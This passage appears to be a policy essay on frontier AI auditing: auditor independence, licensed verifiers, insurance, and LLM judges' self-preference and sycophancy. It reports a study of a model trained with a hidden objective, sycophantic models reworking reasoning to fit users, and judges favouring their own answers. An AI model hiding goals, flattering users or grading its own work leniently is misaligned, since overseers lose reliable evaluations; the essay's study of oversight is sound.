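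Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the fullest set of rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a company's safety practices as a whole, with access to confidential material such as training records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

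Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors protect their independence by disclosing their financial relationships and waiting for a time before moving between auditing and industry. They propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors, and say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

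Some of these rules have a mixed record with human auditors. Disclosure made the advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerate more. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, relies partly on disclosing conflicts of interest, so it may have the same problem. Disclosure works better when it leads people to avoid conflicts, but an evaluator with only a few possible clients may be unable to avoid them.

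Standard contracts could stop a developer from dismissing an auditor partway through an audit or suppressing the report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. Prosecutors allege that Vale replaced Tractebel this way.

Stricter rules would cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client and bar lead auditors from owning shares in companies they audit. Accountants already have rules like these. Under their international ethics code, a listed client may threaten a firm's independence once it provides more than 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each one below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. It could also test the products of companies that build on the models, but those companies are often the developers' customers.

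A cap on the share of revenue an audit firm can earn from one client would not have addressed the problem at Arthur Andersen, where Enron was a small client for the firm but the whole job of David Duncan, who led the audit. The cap would also have to apply to the lead auditor, but an expert who can audit only one kind of AI model may have no other clients.

The ban on shares is also hard to meet, because many of the people who know how frontier models are trained learned it at a frontier developer, and developers pay their staff partly in shares. Brundage and several of his co-authors used to work at OpenAI, which shows how small the field is, though it doesn't mean that any of them owns its shares. Former employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a rule requiring auditors to sell first could exclude them for years. Giving up the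 shares instead might cost an expert far more than an auditor earns.

If an evaluator holds $1 million of shares in a developer and an unfavourable report would cut their value by 5%, the report would cost her $50,000. The fixed-fee agents who valued E-Settle favoured their side even though they had nothing to gain, so it would be rash to assume that she could ignore such a loss. A practical compromise would let shareholders advise an audit team on technical questions but not lead it or decide its conclusions. Hiring team leaders from universities and security firms and teaching them about AI would also help.

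A pooled fund would address evaluators' financial dependence on developers more directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay for outside assessments through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, except that the factories there did not run the pool. An evaluator paid through the developers' own industry body would depend less on any one developer but might still avoid upsetting them as a group.

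### Licensed private verifiers

Several lawmakers want to formalise outside evaluation by licensing private companies to do it. Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, which she calls regulatory markets. A government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify developers against those outcomes. The policy researcher Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, which he compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

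The case for independent verification organizations (IVOs) rests on the weaknesses of ordinary regulation. Officials know less about frontier models than the companies do, and a law may be out of date within a year. Governments also struggle to hire AI engineers on official salaries. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, argues in a statement for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. A verifier that found a better test could use it without waiting for a legislature.

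In July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is now in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require annual audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. For the very largest, licensed IVOs would also continually assess whether those frameworks are good enough, according to BillTrack50. These assessments matter more here because a company can follow a lenient framework perfectly, just as the Brumadinho dam passed a threshold of 1.05. PolicyRisk puts the revenue threshold for the largest developers at $5 billion and notes that the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

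A bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress would not have required evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported after Politico published the text in October 2026.

States have moved faster than Congress. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law Illinois passed in July is the first in the country to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court.

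An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. That version failed, but a weaker one became law on 9 September 2026. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 2028, but doesn't require developers to use one. In a lawsuit, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

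This is better than a legal shield, which would make a certificate extremely valuable and so give developers a stronger reason to look for one that is easy to get. Under the final law, a court can still ask who did the audit, who paid for it and what it left out.

### Who would choose the verifier

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, points out that under most of these schemes the developer would choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. This is an obvious weakness, because an IVO known for strictness might attract no customers.

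| Scheme | Compulsory | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yes, from 2028 | Developer | Developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer | Developer, at market rates |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Developer | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | For the largest developers | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer |
| Mandatory insurance (proposed) | Yes | Insurer | Insurer, from premiums |
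| Gujarat's reformed audits | Yes | Random draw | Central pool, in the trial |

The evidence from other professions mostly supports the objection. Gujarat's pollution auditors were licensed too, and they still passed plants that were over the limit. A licence gives an auditor a reason to be honest only if somebody checks the work. The FRONTIER Act would have federal officials oversee IVOs. How much this would help depends on whether those officials would repeat any of the tests or only read the paperwork.

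Under SB 813, an IVO may not accept a fee that depends on the result of its assessment. This rule is sensible but won't achieve much, because the E-Settle agents were biased even on a flat fee. The law also doesn't mention the next contract, which is usually the most valuable thing a client can offer.

California passed a companion law, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors who check compliance with state law to join a state register by 2029. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans job talks only during the audit. It also bans any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.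 Sarbanes-Oxley is stricter about senior jobs, with a one-year waiting period.

The looser rule may have been adopted because experts are scarce, and a year's wait in each direction would exclude many people who can do the work. But auditors who are barred from discussing a job during an audit can still hope to get one afterward.

Illinois requires developers to post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This is an improvement on Gujarat, where the public couldn't read the audits even after the reform. If several developers publish audits by the same firm, outsiders can at least see whether that firm ever reports problems.

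Supporters of IVOs also rely on competition and on holding verifiers accountable for outcomes. Both safeguards are weaker than they sound. Competition improves quality when the buyer wants quality, but a developer may want a quick certificate. And if the outcome is a rare catastrophe, a bad verifier can go undetected for years. If an IVO certifies a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster will expose the mistake in the next ten years. Credit-rating agencies benefited from the same delay until the 2008 financial crisis.

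These problems don't rule out private verifiers, since Gujarat's auditors were private firms both before and after the reform. A government could license several IVOs, let them compete to develop better tests, and assign them to developers itself. It could pay them from a levy and give more work to those whose findings proved accurate. This would keep most of what Hadfield and Ball want from a market and answer the main objection to their scheme. IVOs could no longer win customers by charging less, but low prices were one of the warning signs in Gujarat.

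OpenAI supported both California AI auditing bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI's support may be sincere, but a voluntary scheme in which it can choose its own auditor also requires very little of the company.

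### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes replacing IVOs with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to insure itself against the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. If the insurer was too lenient, it would lose its own money. Joshua Ronen proposes the same approach for company accounts, with an insurer hiring the auditor.

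This changes the assessor's loyalty as well as its pay, because an insurer's engineers would work for the party that bears the cost when something goes wrong. Unlike METR, the insurer could also refuse to cover a model if the developer wouldn't let it see the evidence, and the developer couldn't release the model without cover.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, is a good precedent for having insurers appoint evaluators. It sent its own inspectors to examine the boilers it insured, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. Insurers have no comparable record of AI models helping people make biological weapons, so they would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

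An insurer's incentive is also weakest for large catastrophes, because it pays only up to the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer would have little reason to spend more than $1 million a year on removing the danger, and might instead accept the risk and add the cost to the premium.

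Raising the limit would help, but few insurers could pay $500 billion, and a company that goes bankrupt doesn't pay the rest. This is why the United States doesn't rely on insurance alone for nuclear power. Plant operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident up to a legal limit, while a government agency sets and enforces the safety rules.

Insurers don't always inspect what they insure either. In 2007 Tom Baker and Sean Griffith published a study based on interviews with people in the business of insuring company directors against lawsuits. These insurers would pay for some of the damage from an accounting scandal, so they should want to prevent one, yet the study found that they did almost nothing to monitor their clients' management. They charged riskier companies somewhat more, but the managers buying the insurance were paying with shareholders' money.

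Developers would probably still choose their insurer, so they could shop for a cheap one. This is less worrying than shopping for a lenient auditor, because an insurer that underestimates the risk can expect to lose money. However, the loss may come long after the underwriter who approved the policy has collected a bonus. The insurer would then have the right incentive but the underwriter would not, just as Andersen had an incentive to protect its reputation that David Duncan did not share.

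Some insurers have asked to exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject these requests. If insurers refused to offer cover, a compulsory insurance scheme would amount to a ban or, more likely, put pressure on the government to insure developers itself.

Insurance therefore looks most useful for frequent, limited harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files or breaking into another company's systems, because insurers could learn from claims and a policy could cover the full loss. Insurance is a poor substitute for public oversight of the disasters that the FRONTIER Act is mainly about, though an insurer's assessment could be a useful second opinion on them.

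### No agreed answer to check against

Gujarat's back-checks relied on a settled method and a legal limit, but evaluators of AI have no settled method and, for most dangers, no legal limit. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, and gave this as a reason to oppose AB 1405.

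Two evaluators could test whether the same model can break into a well-defended network and accurately report different results. One might give it an hour and basic tools and find that it succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, while the other gives it a day and better tools and finds that it succeeds in 9. A developer would prefer the first result. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a back-check, as in Gujarat, it would mainly reward them for using the same method as the back-checker, even if that method understated what the model can do.

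The model may also have changed by the time anyone checks. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A developer could keep a frozen copy of each tested model, with its settings and tools, so that a second evaluator could repeat some of the tests. This would expose invented results and careless work, though it would not show whether the tests were hard enough.

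Planting a known fault comes closer to a real back-check. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. A regulator could test evaluators in the same way before licensing them, and repeat the test without warning. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good score wouldn't prove that an evaluator could find accidental faults.

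The experiment also suggests how much access matters, although only one team had to work without it. An auditor of company accounts has a legal right to see the books, and Gujarat's auditors had physical access to the chimneys. An evaluator of AI usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. None of the rules about fees or shares would remove this dependence. A non-profit with $71 million and no clients can still lose its work if developers stop cooperating with it.

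Developers have good reason to be careful about access. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it without safeguards. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators could work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, so that the most sensitive material never leaves, but this makes their visits short and easy for the developer to end.

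A legal right of access would change this more than another rule about conflicts of interest. Two policy experts, in an article quoted by Common Dreams, called for a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to hand over documents. They noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face break-in did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". American air-crash investigators don't need the airline's consent, and they decide what period to examine. The proposed federal body could still hire METR, which would then get its access from the government instead of from OpenAI. It would also face METR's other problem, which is that a small team can't read 1,300 long transcripts without using an AI model to judge them.

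## AI models judging their own work

Like METR's investigators, developers who test a model have more text than people can read. One safety test can produce thousands of answers, and a simple program can grade them only if each question has a single right answer. It can't assess whether medical advice is complete or a refusal was reasonable. So developers often have a language model score the answers against a list of criteria. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM (large language model) judge.

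LLM judges are cheaper and faster than people. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in an early test on ordinary chat. They can also do well on subtler questions. In *FIGS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots tell users what they want to hear, the judge matched human labels slightly better than the human labellers matched one another.

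The AI model judging a set of answers is often the same model that wrote them, or a closely related one. Self-preference means that a model scores its own text higher than unrelated judges do.

### Measuring self-preference

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng defined the term "self-preference" in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models compare summaries of news articles and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. They used the word "self" without claiming that a model has any notion of itself, since a model could prefer its own text without recognising it.

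The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a model judging answers picks its own over a rival's, but its own answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this with "gold" scores that stand in for true quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answer 9 and a rival's answer 6, while the gold scores are 8 and 6. The judge's answer deserved a two-point lead, so only one point of the three-point gap is overrating. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when stronger models got an answer wrong, they were more biased towards it than weaker models were towards their own wrong answers.

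The most useful recent figures come from a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

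| Model | Average place from the other judges | Average place from itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

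The two columns of places are calculated from the published win rates. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 moved its own answers up by nearly one place, which was close to the most it could, since the other judges already put them second on average. The two Qwen models lost most of their comparisons even when they were the judges, so a count of wins alone would not have shown their bias.

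Removing the list of criteria left the AI judges' average self-preference almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, by about 0.09 places. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or reasoning, and hiding names won't remove the bias.

Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers in the study by Ansari and colleagues. The other seven judges' ratings are only a proxy for correctness, so a model that disagrees with them about its own answer may sometimes be right. All the judges also tended to prefer longer answers, which a busy doctor might not.

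### Its own mistakes and other models' mistakes

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* using questions that a judge had got wrong. They asked the judge to choose between its own wrong answer and a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again.

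On 58 multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% chance of being the better one, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 23-percentage-point difference can come from the answer being its own, and the rest is ordinary bad judgement.

After this correction, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's.

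However, most of these models were small and are now old, and the remaining bias tended to be larger in larger models. In one instruction-following test, this bias was about zero for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and 5, 9 and 12 points for the next three. The 10.4% may therefore be too low for current models. The medical study didn't include this control, so nobody knows how much of its 1.22 places would remain with it.

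The correction also matters more to a psychologist than to someone who needs a judge to catch mistakes. Llama had a 65% chance of missing an error of its own, and the error would do the same harm whether Llama missed it through favouritism or ignorance.

### Judging research proposals

Safety work often involves questions that nobody can check against a right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, which developers hope to automate. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

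The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best score would reach about 60% nearly half the time, by a rough calculation. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests that the result wasn't only luck.

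Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

The 77% is an estimate. Baig and colleagues often combined scores from different people because no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

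Both figures make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers had selected the clearest cases. Before the discussions and without filtering by confidence, they agreed only 53% of the time. A developer who wanted a favourable opinion of an ordinary proposal could probably find a qualified person who sincerely held one.

In the recorded discussions, about a third of people's disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered. Careful reading can fix only the first kind. A reader discussing *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, so more time might have helped.

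Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts to reach the same results. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that AI agents could reduce safety failures such as deception in small models, as measured by public benchmarks. These results suggest that developers should trust a model's research more when they can check whether it worked without relying on a model's opinion.

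### Giving the asker what they seem to want

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is a closer parallel to an auditor's wish to keep a client than self-preference is. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants for comments on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The assistants commented more positively on the same text when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it.

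Sycophancy can also affect how a model reasons. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes models that were given an image and a user's false claim about it, and that reworked their reasoning to fit the claim instead of checking it against the image. They sometimes did this even when their final answer didn't change. This closely resembles motivated reasoning, although the models were answering questions rather than grading work.

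Baig and colleagues found a related problem when models judged proposals that each responded to a question. The instructions told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When two proposals responded to the same question, the models' explanations suggested that how well they answered it still drove the choice 42% of the time. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. The models were giving too much weight to what the asker had requested, which is different from guessing that the asker hopes for a pass.

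*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that leading instructions can sway a model's judgements, and evaluation instructions can easily be leading. For example, "Confirm that this response is safe" suggests an answer, as Anthropic's staff survey did.

A better test would copy the 2013 experiment on forensic psychologists. A researcher could give an AI judge the same transcripts twice, once on behalf of a team that hopes to release the model being tested and once on behalf of a team paid to find faults in it. Unlike the psychologists, the judge can start afresh each time, so the researcher could measure how much each score changed.

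### Whether this is self-serving bias

The AI judges' bias statistically resembles self-serving bias in people, and we couldn't tell the two apart from the scores alone. The buyers' and sellers' agents who valued E-Settle each favored their own side when assessing the same company. The eight AI medical judges likewise favored their own work when scoring the same answers.

This is not enough to show self-serving bias in the psychological sense. In people, that bias comes from having a stake or a side, and the medical judges had no apparent stake in their rankings. A simpler explanation is that the same training shapes both what a language model writes and what it scores highly. Similarly, a cook who likes salt and seasons his soup to taste will probably rank it highly in a blind tasting, even if he doesn't know it's his or care who wins. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges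 gave higher scores than people did to text that was predictable to the model.

To show a bias closer to the human one, researchers would have to vary the judging model's stake in the result while keeping the text the same. They could randomly tell the model that an answer was its own when it wasn't, or that developers would retire the lowest-ranked model. If the scores moved in the judging model's favour, a preference for text like its own could not explain the change. The medical study used only true labels, which slightly weakened the model's preference for its own answers.

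Sycophancy is harder to classify as self-serving bias. Developers train models partly on human approval, and people tend to approve of agreement. A model may therefore have learned to please without aiming to get anything from the user. An auditor who favours a client out of habit is similar, but he still has a stake in keeping the client.

Ethical fading fits even less well, because scores can't show whether an LLM judge ever noticed the moral side of a decision.

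### When a developer uses its own model as the judge

If a model fails to identify some advice as dangerous, it is more likely both to give that advice and to pass it when grading. It is then worst at catching the errors that most need to be caught. People who check their own work have the same difficulty, but a developer may use one model to grade millions of answers.

Using a different model from the same developer as the judge may not reduce the bias much. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't isolate how much models favour other models in their family.

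In METR's investigation at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts. It later showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models judging medical answers. That is a reason to have a model from another company read some of the same transcripts, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol misled METR, because ranking medical answers is very different from searching transcripts for misconduct.

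Developers can also easily choose a lenient judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three judges checked the same chatbot responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. One flagged 42.1% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 30.6%. A developer could therefore cut its reported rate by more than a quarter by switching from the first judge to the last, without changing its chatbot. Naming the judge before the test, and publishing results from a second judge, would make this harder.

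Choosing the AI judge that agrees best with human experts can remove a strict judge by accident. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay for the Thai bar exam that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. A model that marked like the first examiner would agree poorly with the panel's average, so this method would reject it, even if that examiner was the only one to notice a serious error. The same could happen to a model that rates risks like one worried safety researcher.

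A panel of judges from different companies is a better option. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families tracked human ratings better than one large model did. Developers who don't want to send confidential transcripts to a rival can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The judge in *FIGS* came from a family of open-weight models.

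People could then review the cases where the panel disagrees. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the two main judges disagreed on 20% to 23% of cases, so this would spare people most of the reading. They would also need to check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, because models from different companies can still make the same mistake.
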